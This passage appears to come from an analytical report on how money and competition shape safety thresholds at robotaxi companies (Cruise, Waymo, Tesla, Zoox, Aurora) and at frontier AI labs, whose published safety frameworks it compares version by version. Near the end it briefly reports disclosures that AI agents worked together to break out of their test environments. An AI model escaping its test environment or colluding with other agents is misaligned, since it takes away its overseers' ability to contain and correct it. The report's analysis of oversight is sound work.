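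GM's explanation does not settle whether the crash led it to close Cruise. A company has little reason to mention its worst accident in an announcement to shareholders, and both of the reasons GM gave were partly results of the crash. The market looked more competitive to GM because Waymo had kept growing while Cruise's cars were parked. Alex Roy, a consultant and former self-driving executive, told The New York Times in May 2024 that Cruise would need three to five years "at best" to catch up technologically. At $2 billion a year, that would have cost GM another $6 billion to $10 billion, and Waymo would have kept advancing during that time.

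The crash therefore probably explains why GM left in 2024 rather than later. Without it, Cruise would have kept expanding for a while, but it would still have needed billions of dollars a year from GM, which could earn money sooner from driver assistance. GM might well have reached Ford's conclusion a few years later. Cruise's closure was not inevitable, though, because if it had kept pace with Waymo, it could have attracted the outside investors whom GM failed to find on acceptable terms in 2024.

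### What other companies and investors could learn

Philip Koopman told Reuters that the cost of a bad crash "could be the whole company", especially if the company seems to have paid too little attention to safety. He called this a reason to be careful even when investors want quick progress. This is the argument from continuation value, and Cruise gave managers a recent example. The example is less clear than he suggests, because the DMV also punished Cruise for what it failed to disclose. A manager could conclude that a company survives a bad crash by telling regulators everything immediately, which is useful to know but does not prevent the crash.

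Investors were still willing to fund robotaxis after the crash. Waymo was worth $45 billion after raising money in October 2024, a year later, according to The Star's *GM abandons robotaxi operations derailed by accident* (2024). If anything, the crash seems to have helped Waymo, Cruise's main rival. When a crash helps a rival, it does more harm to the company responsible and gives that company a stronger reason to be careful. Waymo also had a technical lead by then, so its valuation does not show how much investors were paying for its safety record.

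The closure was less encouraging about investors' willingness to wait for revenue. GM was not short of money. In November 2023, weeks after the suspension, its board approved a plan to buy back $10 billion of its own shares, about as much as it had put into Cruise in eight years. When GM announced the end of the robotaxi programme, its shares rose about 3% in after-hours trading. Jason Petitte, an analyst at an asset management firm that had recently sold its GM shares, told Reuters that the decision removed an "overhang".

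Managers at other subsidiaries could see that a rich parent company may stop paying even after it has replaced the leadership and slowed the work. That gives them a reason to show results before their own parent loses patience, which works against the caution Koopman hoped would come from the crash. This conflict is weaker at a company whose owner regards robotaxis as a main business and can fund many more years of losses.

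## Waymo and its rivals up to December 2026

Waymo has lost money for more than a decade, but its owner kept funding it after Ford, Volkswagen and General Motors had stopped funding their self-driving companies. If long-term funding protects a company's safety threshold, the effect should be clearest at Waymo. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But in 2026 they kept driving into freeway roadworks, even after Waymo had changed their software to prevent it, and in November California barred them from its freeways.

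### Who pays for Waymo

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, and Google and its parent company, Alphabet, were its only funders until 2020. Waymo has since raised about $27 billion in four rounds. Alphabet took part in all of them, so only some of that money came from outside investors.

| Year | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $3 billion | Not published |
| 2021 | $2.5 billion | Not published |
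| 2024 | $5.6 billion | About $45 billion |
| 2026 | $16 billion | $126 billion |

Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's results separately, but the division containing Waymo lost $4.4 billion in 2024, about $7.5 billion in 2025, and $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Alphabet can afford these losses much more easily than GM could afford Cruise. The 2024 loss equaled about 4% of Alphabet's operating profit, whereas in 2023 GM was spending on Cruise at a rate equal to about a quarter of its 2022 profit.

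The investors who joined in 2026, when Waymo had about 3,000 cars, valued the company at roughly $42 million per car. That valuation makes sense only if the fleet becomes many times larger.

The earlier inequality gives a rough idea of how cautious such a company should be. If Waymo accounts for the division's whole loss, now about $8 billion a year, and its funding is secure, then it should accept a year's delay that reduces the chance of ruin by more than about 6.5 percentage points. Taking the cars off one kind of road for a few weeks costs far less, so Waymo should be willing to do it for a much smaller reduction in risk.

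### How Waymo decides that a service is ready

Waymo has published much about its safety threshold but keeps the most important numbers private. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes checks on the hardware, the car's driving, and the operations that support it. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025) lists twelve criteria for approving a new software release, including the predicted collision rate and how well the car follows traffic rules. California's DMV used the phrase "unreasonable risk" in its 2026 rules without defining it, so Waymo's 2025 paper is one of the few detailed accounts of what it might mean.

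One of Waymo's tests requires its software to match a simulated driver who is sober and never looks away from the danger. For a 2022 study, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated 16 cases in which another road user had created the danger. The simulated driver avoided 10 of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 12. This standard is more demanding than the average motorist's performance, but Waymo chose the crashes, built the simulated driver and ran the test itself.

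Waymo also removed safety drivers from its cars more slowly than Cruise did. According to Fortune, Waymo tested with safety drivers for 20 million miles. By RAND's method, that is several times the distance needed to compare injury rates with those of human drivers, but far too short to compare death rates. Miles with a safety driver are also weaker evidence than driverless miles, because the driver prevents some of the crashes that the test is meant to reveal.

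Waymo began sending employees on driverless freeway trips around Phoenix in January 2024. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reported that the first public riders followed on 12 November 2025, in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, described a similar sequence for new cities, with trials on closed courses before phased testing on public roads. Nearly two years of freeway trips with employees did not prepare the cars for the roadworks they encountered in 2026.

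### How Waymo calculates its 82% reduction

Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The reduction was 95% for crashes causing serious injury or worse, and 93% for injury crashes involving pedestrians.

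Waymo's researchers do this analysis. They explained the method in a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, when Waymo's total was 56.7 million miles. The count of Waymo's crashes comes from reports the company must file with NHTSA and includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. To calculate the human crash rate, the researchers divided police-recorded crashes by the estimated miles people drove in the same areas. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

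The researchers then raised the human rate by nearly half, because NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. This adjustment favours Waymo, but it is reasonable, since Waymo has to report minor injuries that private motorists might never mention. Without it, an 82% reduction would still be about 74%.

The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, reached a similar result using claims data. It compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers and found 92% fewer injury claims. Claims depend partly on who was at fault, so they are a useful check on the crash figures, but Waymo staff co-wrote that study too.

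Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so an average over several years may not describe the cars now on the road. He also thinks the public will accept an expansion of robotaxis only if they are "magnitudes safer" than human drivers.

There is still too little data to tell whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate RAND used, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths in 270 million miles. At least two people had died in crashes involving a Waymo car by the end of 2025, in both cases after another vehicle ran into it. With numbers this small, chance could easily hide a large difference in either direction.

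### School buses

In the autumn of 2025 a Waymo car in Georgia drove round a stopped school bus while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after press coverage. Waymo was driving about two million miles a week by then, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened already.

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release on 20 August introduced a fault in how its cars responded to stopped school buses. Waymo programs its cars not to get in the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and the release changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. After the release, the software could treat a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive it on to clear the way while the stop arm was still out.

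Koopman suspected that complaints about stranded cars had led Cruise to program the pullover that dragged a pedestrian. The evidence about Waymo is more direct, because the company itself told NHTSA that a feature for keeping traffic moving had overridden a safety rule.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case of one of its cars illegally passing a school bus on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October the Field Safety Committee, a group of managers, decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release. All 3,067 affected cars had it by 17 November. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a formal recall on 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. NHTSA sent its detailed questions the next day, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The cars had received 12 citations and had hit nobody.

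Authorities in Texas asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but it refused because it believed the correction was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The correction was not enough. The NTSB is investigating incidents with school buses in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, two months after every car had the new software. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations it is examining happened after the recall software was installed, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools had recorded six. Waymo replied that it had received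 no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). A later update may have worked, although police do not see every violation.

Waymo handled disclosure much better than Cruise had. On 23 January 2026 one of its cars hit and slightly injured a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the written report five days later, on the deadline. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.

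### Roadworks and the freeway ban

Between 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into freeway construction zones. The Field Safety Committee met on 20 April and restricted freeway driving there until staff had improved the cars' information about planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into active construction lanes. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and The American Bazaar (2026) reported that this suspension covered all of Waymo's freeway service.

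Waymo gave these dates in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 cars. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zones or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo's remedy was to improve recognition, raise the priority of construction zones and slow the car when it might be in one. It also made its remote assistance staff better able to help a car that had already entered a zone.

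Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, after a break of about five weeks. Sataua dates the return of freeway rides to late July, so the cars may have been back on freeways before passengers could ride in them there.

The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported eight cases of Waymo cars entering closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo changed the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, and three days later three more cars drove into lanes marked closed with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

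On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. It told KQED that their freeway operations were an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones with construction workers in them (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). It cited three cars that had entered a closure near Burlingame, and another that seemed to be trying to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo can return to freeways once it has shown the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

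Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every state, and announced the pause on 17 November. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no remedy for that fault yet, so it is keeping its cars off freeways for now. The other concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's signals, lost sight of the officer and then had a collision. Waymo had finished correcting that fault on 6 November.

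### Did Waymo or a regulator act first?

Waymo has a mixed record of stopping before a regulator makes it stop.

| Problem | What Waymo did | What a regulator did | Who acted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, 2025 | Corrected the software from 5 November; kept driving near schools | NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October | Regulator |
| Flooded roads, spring 2026 | Limited service in bad weather by 20 April; filed a recall in May | No earlier public action | Waymo |
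| Construction zones, April and May 2026 | Restricted freeway driving on about 20 April and again on 19 May | No earlier public action | Waymo |
| Hand signals, autumn 2026 | Corrected the software by 6 November | No earlier public action | Waymo, after a collision |
| Closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Changed the software on 6 November; announced a nationwide pause on 17 November | The DMV barred driverless freeway driving on 11 November | Regulator |

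Waymo was at its most careful in the flood recall. It explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars could slow down for a flooded lane on a fast road but fail to stop. It had no permanent remedy, so it tightened its weather limits and changed its maps. NHTSA confirmed that every car had these changes more than two weeks before Waymo filed the recall.

The May suspension is also good evidence that Waymo has a working safeguard. The Field Safety Committee took the cars off freeways within a day, whereas Cruise's leaders had refused to ground their fleet after a much worse event. A Waymo representative quoted in eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* called the restriction voluntary and said the company had notified regulators itself. No public evidence contradicts this, though officials may have pressured Waymo privately.

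Waymo accepted more incidents before stopping in the autumn than it had in the spring. In May, seven entries in one day led to a suspension the next morning. In October and early November, eight entries led only to a software change, and Waymo kept using freeways until the DMV intervened. It may have reacted more slowly because the later entries were spread over five weeks, or because they were less serious. It may also have become more reluctant to stop after telling passengers and regulators that it had fixed the problem.

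Lost fares are an unlikely reason. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week. If a quarter of them used freeways and cost $20 each, pausing freeway rides would lose Waymo about $2.5 million a week, while the Alphabet division that includes Waymo was already losing nearly $160 million a week. Freeways matter more to Waymo's growth, because long trips across a large city are slow without them. Insurance Journal described the freeway service as a way to compete better with taxis and ride-hailing companies.

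The nationwide pause went further than the DMV's order, which applied only in California. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported that Waymo had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, and that three of those (Phoenix, Miami and Austin) were outside California. But Waymo would have found it hard to justify running its cars on freeways in Arizona just after a regulator had described them as an imminent hazard. The pause in those states is therefore weaker evidence of caution than the one in May.

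In 2023 the DMV suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits. This time it changed one condition of Waymo's permit, as Potter described in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, and did not restrict the service on city streets. A regulator can use a limited penalty sooner and on less evidence, and a company has less reason to hide a problem when admitting it no longer puts the whole business at risk. The drawback is that a company has less to fear from a restriction on one kind of road than from losing its permit.

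### How a low crash rate and an "imminent hazard" can both be true

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is an average, so its cars could still perform poorly on freeways, which can have contributed little to that figure. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, and suspended them for more than a month before the data ended. If 5 million of the 270 million miles were on freeways, and Waymo's cars had three times the human rate of injury crashes there, the overall reduction would fall only to about 77%, assuming the rate elsewhere stayed the same.

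The average also includes only crashes that have happened. None of the 11 entries into closed lanes that autumn caused a collision or an injury, but if each had a 20% chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a 9% chance that none of them did. Workers in a closed lane have no protection from a car at freeway speed, so the DMV had good reason not to wait for a collision.

A software fault also differs from a human mistake because every car in the fleet shares it. One driver misreading a row of cones tells us little about the next driver, but seven Waymo cars made the same error in the same area on one day. The risk therefore grows with the fleet and continues until engineers find the cause. By November they had made two attempts, and the cars were still driving into closed lanes.

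The two claims are also relevant to different decisions. Someone deciding whether robotaxis should exist at all would want to know whether they injure fewer people overall, and on Waymo's evidence they do. The DMV had to decide whether to allow one kind of driving while a known fault remained. It could stop the freeway trips and keep nearly all the benefit of the safer driving on city streets.

Waymo's Safety Board used the first kind of reasoning when it considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. If Waymo's cars do so less often, they reduce the danger to children on average, even with the fault. But Waymo could easily have avoided most of the remaining danger by staying away from school routes at the start and end of the school day.

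### Growth while the faults remained

Waymo's recalls covered 3,067 cars in December 2025 and 4,488 in November 2026, an increase of 46% that gives a rough measure of the company's growth. On 21 November 2025, while the school-bus investigation was open, the DMV approved a much larger service area that included San Diego and Sacramento, as Waymo told the CPUC. The company planned to serve more than 20 cities in 2026 and was operating in 15 by November. In October 2026, Claims Journal carried reports that Waymo intended to expand its fleet fivefold to 20,000 cars, which is the top of the range of fleet sizes at which BCG expects a robotaxi company to break even.

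Faster growth would produce more incidents even if the cars were no worse. Waymo's weekly mileage roughly doubled between October 2025 and February 2026, so the same error rate per mile would have roughly doubled the number of errors each week. A growing fleet also meets unusual situations sooner. The number of recalls therefore doesn't show that Waymo lowered its safety threshold, and some companies might have made the same changes without filing recalls.

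Waymo's decisions to return to service are more revealing. It wrongly concluded in November 2025 that it had fixed a fault with school buses, and in June 2026 that it had fixed one with construction zones. It kept adding cars and cities while it learned that the fixes had failed. A stricter company might have required several months of freeway driving through real roadworks with safety drivers before letting its cars return without them. According to Sataua, Waymo has kept testing on freeways with people behind the wheel during the current pause.

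No document or witness has connected these decisions to Waymo's investors. Optimism about a software fix would be enough to explain them, and Waymo's good crash record may have encouraged that optimism. Competition is a less obvious motive than it was for Cruise, since Waymo was well ahead of its American rivals. Alphabet's patience meant Waymo didn't have to fear losing its funding during a delay, but Waymo still wanted to grow, and its owners can't earn a return on a $126 billion company unless it does.

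### Tesla, Zoox and Aurora

Tesla pays for its robotaxis out of a profitable car business, as GM did. Tesla's profit was $3.8 billion in 2025. GM's shares rose when it dropped robotaxis, but much of Tesla's market value depends on investors' belief in them. That makes Tesla less likely to abandon the work and gives it a stronger reason to show progress. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, also has a personal reason, because a pay award that shareholders approved for him in November 2025 includes a milestone of a million robotaxis in commercial operation.

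Tesla nevertheless began cautiously. When it opened its service in Austin in June 2025, every car carried an employee in the passenger seat who could stop it. Tesla started removing these employees in January 2026, from a few cars at first. The early safety record was poor. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the cars were performing four to eight times worse than human drivers. That estimate rests on a small number of crashes over less than a million miles, and some were minor bumps that a private driver would not have reported. Waymo publishes descriptions of its crashes, but Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold its own as confidential, so outsiders can't examine Tesla's crashes closely.

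Zoox has an even richer owner in Amazon, which bought it in 2020, and it had not yet charged any passengers when it opened its Las Vegas service in September 2025. After one of its cars crashed there in April 2025, Zoox stopped all driverless driving, corrected the software and filed a recall before it resumed. One would expect this from a company with secure funding and almost no revenue to lose. But federal rules also kept Zoox from running a normal paid service until NHTSA granted it an exemption in July 2026, so it gave up little by pausing. Its caution will be easier to judge once it has paying customers.

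Aurora had the weakest finances of the three. It is a listed company with no parent to support it, and in the second quarter of 2025 it had about $1 million in revenue and an operating loss of about $230 million. After years of promising investors a launch, it began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston at the start of that quarter, but within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat.

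The theory of window dressing predicts that such a company would resist such a public retreat. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, did write that the company did not think an observer was necessary for safety, and that the truck manufacturer PACCAR had asked for one because the truck contained prototype parts. The observer was there only to watch, so Aurora could still say that the software was driving by itself. Aurora also had more than $1 billion in cash and securities, enough to absorb a delay.

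Aurora's market has grown since April 2026, when California opened its roads to driverless vehicles weighing more than 10,001 pounds (California State Assembly, 2026). The change makes longer freight routes possible and further delay more expensive. But Aurora can't build the trucks itself. PACCAR had its name on the vehicle and did not depend on Aurora's launch for funding, so it could insist on a precaution that Aurora's managers would not have chosen.

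## Frontier AI labs' money and their safety thresholds, 2023 to 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue and OpenAI had $10 billion. Anthropic's figure was about 46 times the revenue of the Alphabet division that includes Waymo. The leading AI labs already have revenue, whereas most robotaxi companies had none when they removed their safety drivers. But both labs have promised to spend many years' worth of their current revenue on computing, and both have rewritten their safety thresholds since 2023.

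### Large sales and larger commitments

The Anthropic figures below come from the IPO prospectus it amended on 2 November 2026, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from the press. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) gives its revenue and loss. The figure for its commitments comes from *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (Radar Digital, 2026) and is less certain, because Radar Digital is a small outlet.

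| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, including pay in shares | $567 million | About $13.5 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | 3 cents | $1.35 |
| Spending commitments | $895 billion | $750 billion through 2030 |
| Years of revenue at the third-quarter rate needed to cover them | 13 | 19 |

Anthropic roughly breaks even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and its third-quarter loss includes a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations. OpenAI is in a much weaker position. It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it previously forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027.

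OpenAI still spent far more than it earned in 2025, despite fast growth. Its revenue more than tripled that year, from $3.7 billion to $13 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Its spending reached $34 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026).

Fixed commitments can put a lab under pressure even while its sales grow. Suppose a lab has $60 billion in annual revenue, expects to double it next year, and signs contracts for $80 billion of computing that year. With $30 billion of other costs, it would make a $10 billion profit. If sales grow by only half, to $90 billion, it would lose $20 billion. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026.

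Labs sign these contracts because computing costs much more when they buy it at short notice. Anthropic gave that extra cost as the main reason for its third-quarter loss. Long contracts are cheaper per unit of computing, but the lab can't cut its spending if sales disappoint. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the $895 billion total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments.

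These payments continue while a lab holds back a model for more testing, so they raise C, the cost of waiting in the earlier inequality. Meanwhile, the lab has to sell its older models against newer ones from rivals. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

A pause in training costs a lab less when customers want more computing than it can supply, because the lab can use the idle machines to serve them. OpenAI was short of capacity in September 2026. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to keep enough capacity for existing ones.

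### The autumn fall in AI shares

The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. When a company's shares fall, it has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money, and a lab that cannot cut its spending may have to do so. The fall also reduces the lab's continuation value (what it is worth if it keeps operating), so its owners have less to lose from a disaster.

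OpenAI was the more exposed of the two labs. In early December it was still trying to close a $20 billion funding round, enough for a little over five months at its 2026 burn rate. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, so borrowing is expensive. Two investors told the Financial Times that unless the mood improved, OpenAI might have to go public below the $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking. Its forecasts had not helped. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reported that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

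Anthropic raised money easily in the same market. In November it sold shares in its IPO above the expected price range, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could pay the next year's commitments even if its sales stopped growing.

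### Money with conditions

Some of the labs' funding has come with conditions, as SoftBank's investment in Cruise did. When SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, it announced that the amount could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. The condition gave investors influence over the structure that was supposed to keep OpenAI's safety decisions independent of them. It was not tied to a product launch, so it gave OpenAI no direct reason to release a model sooner.

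Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, part of it tied to milestones, according to *Anthropic's S-1* by Augment, a site that arranges trades in private companies' shares. Milestones based on sales or model launches would give managers a reason to hurry, but those for building data centres would matter much less to safety.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

A safety framework is a lab's published policy that ties levels of capability or risk to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic (2026) lists every version and most of the reasons for the changes. Williams and Freund compare the versions in more detail in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

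| Version | Before | After | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | No published policy | Pause if the safeguards for the next level are not ready | To manage catastrophic risks and give other labs an example |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Test models every three months; weaken safeguards only in an "extreme emergency" | Test every six months; may weaken safeguards if a rival passes the same threshold without equivalent ones | To avoid rushed tests and allow more flexibility |
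| 2.1, March 2025 | One set of thresholds for AI that does AI research | Two separate thresholds, and a new one for help to state weapons programmes | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It need not stop other sophisticated insiders either | Anthropic called the revision minor |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | No commitment to pause; regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals | Pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead |
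| 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | No explicit statement that Anthropic may still pause; no power for its Trust to request outside review | Both added; threshold for new chemical and biological weapons revised | To answer readers' questions and describe the weapons threat better |

Anthropic narrowed the security requirement in version 2.2 eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. A company that revises a requirement just before it has to meet it may be correcting an unrealistic rule or loosening the rule so that it can launch a product. The change was limited, and the rest of the ASL-3 standard still applied.

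Version 3.0 changed much more. Anthropic wrote in its original policy that its system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, explained the change to TIME by saying "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" (quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise*, 2026).

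Anthropic's policy had always included an exception, as Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He acknowledged that readers could easily have thought the old policy bound the company more tightly than it did. The first version allowed weaker safeguards only if, for example, a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic widened the exception to cover a rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and promised to press the US government for regulation if it used the exception. Version 3.0 instead begins with weaker promises for future models, which Anthropic will strengthen if other labs do the same or if it has a clear lead.

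Anthropic remained committed to its ASL-3 safeguards regardless of what rivals do, and promised to try to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is similar. But it moved protection against theft by the most capable governments into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic also raised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The lower of its two old thresholds was the ability to fully replace a junior researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, the company had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only the higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace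 of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the new threshold, based mainly on what it expected from future models. Under version 3.0, meeting the threshold commits the company to pursue goals on its own safety roadmap. It no longer has to produce the written case, although the risk reports may cover some of the same ground.

Anthropic had a reasonable argument for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. California's disengagement reports had a similar problem, because the companies being measured decided what to count. Williams and Freund thought it better for a lab to admit that it would not pause than to leave in place a promise it would break. They also worried that other labs would weaken their commitments in response,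 and argued that a company that believes only collective action can work should campaign harder for regulation.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the labs closely, was more critical. He wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was replacing firm barriers to release with its own judgement that the benefits exceeded the risks. A lab can also use Anthropic's argument about competitors to justify almost any release, as long as one capable rival is less careful.

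A shortage of money probably does not explain version 3.0. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Anthropic gave competition as its reason, which fits the evidence better. But falling behind would also have reduced its sales and made its computing contracts harder to pay for, so its managers had a financial reason to keep up even without a cash shortage.

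### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act independently. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing it only if the risk was high or lower.

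In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the levels to two, high and critical, and defined them by what a model can do. Before release, a model with high capability now needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model with critical capability also needs them during development. OpenAI wanted clearer criteria, but the new wording leaves more to the judgement of whoever decides what is sufficient. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, saying its rules on product use could deal with that risk.

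The same version added a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the level of risk in the world has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other lab's. The clause is narrower than a general right to match competitors, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

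In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to comply with laws in California and the European Union. According to the new document, the older framework still governs the most serious risks, including where OpenAI's practices go beyond the law.

That August, OpenAI concluded that its rules were out of date and began a larger revision. It tightened the permissions and network access of its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually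 become safety cases like the ones California's DMV now requires of robotaxi companies.

This would move part of the threshold from a model's release to its training, which makes sense if a model can do harm inside the lab. OpenAI added in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The 2026 changes mostly reduced OpenAI's discretion, after the 2025 revision had mostly increased it, and they came while the company was losing more money than ever.

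### Less time for testing, and researchers who left

Most of what outsiders have heard about labs loosening their safety standards has come from current and former staff. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of the OpenAI team working on how to control future systems much smarter than people. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research. His complaint connects safety with money more directly than most, because safety researchers were competing with products for computing power, the lab's most expensive resource.

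In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some of its latest models. A person who tested GPT-4, released two years earlier, had six months, and said some of its dangerous capabilities came to light only after two. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. That is plausible for tests that software can score, but less so for dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

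More employees resigned in 2026. Siddiqui linked OpenAI's growing caution that September to these resignations, to public warnings from former researchers, and to disclosures that AI agents had worked together to break out of their test environments. Resignations show that some well-informed people disagreed with the lab's priorities, but not how common that disagreement was, because satisfied employees seldom announce their views. Resignations can also make a lab less careful, because the staff most likely to object have left.

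### Two pauses and a shelved model

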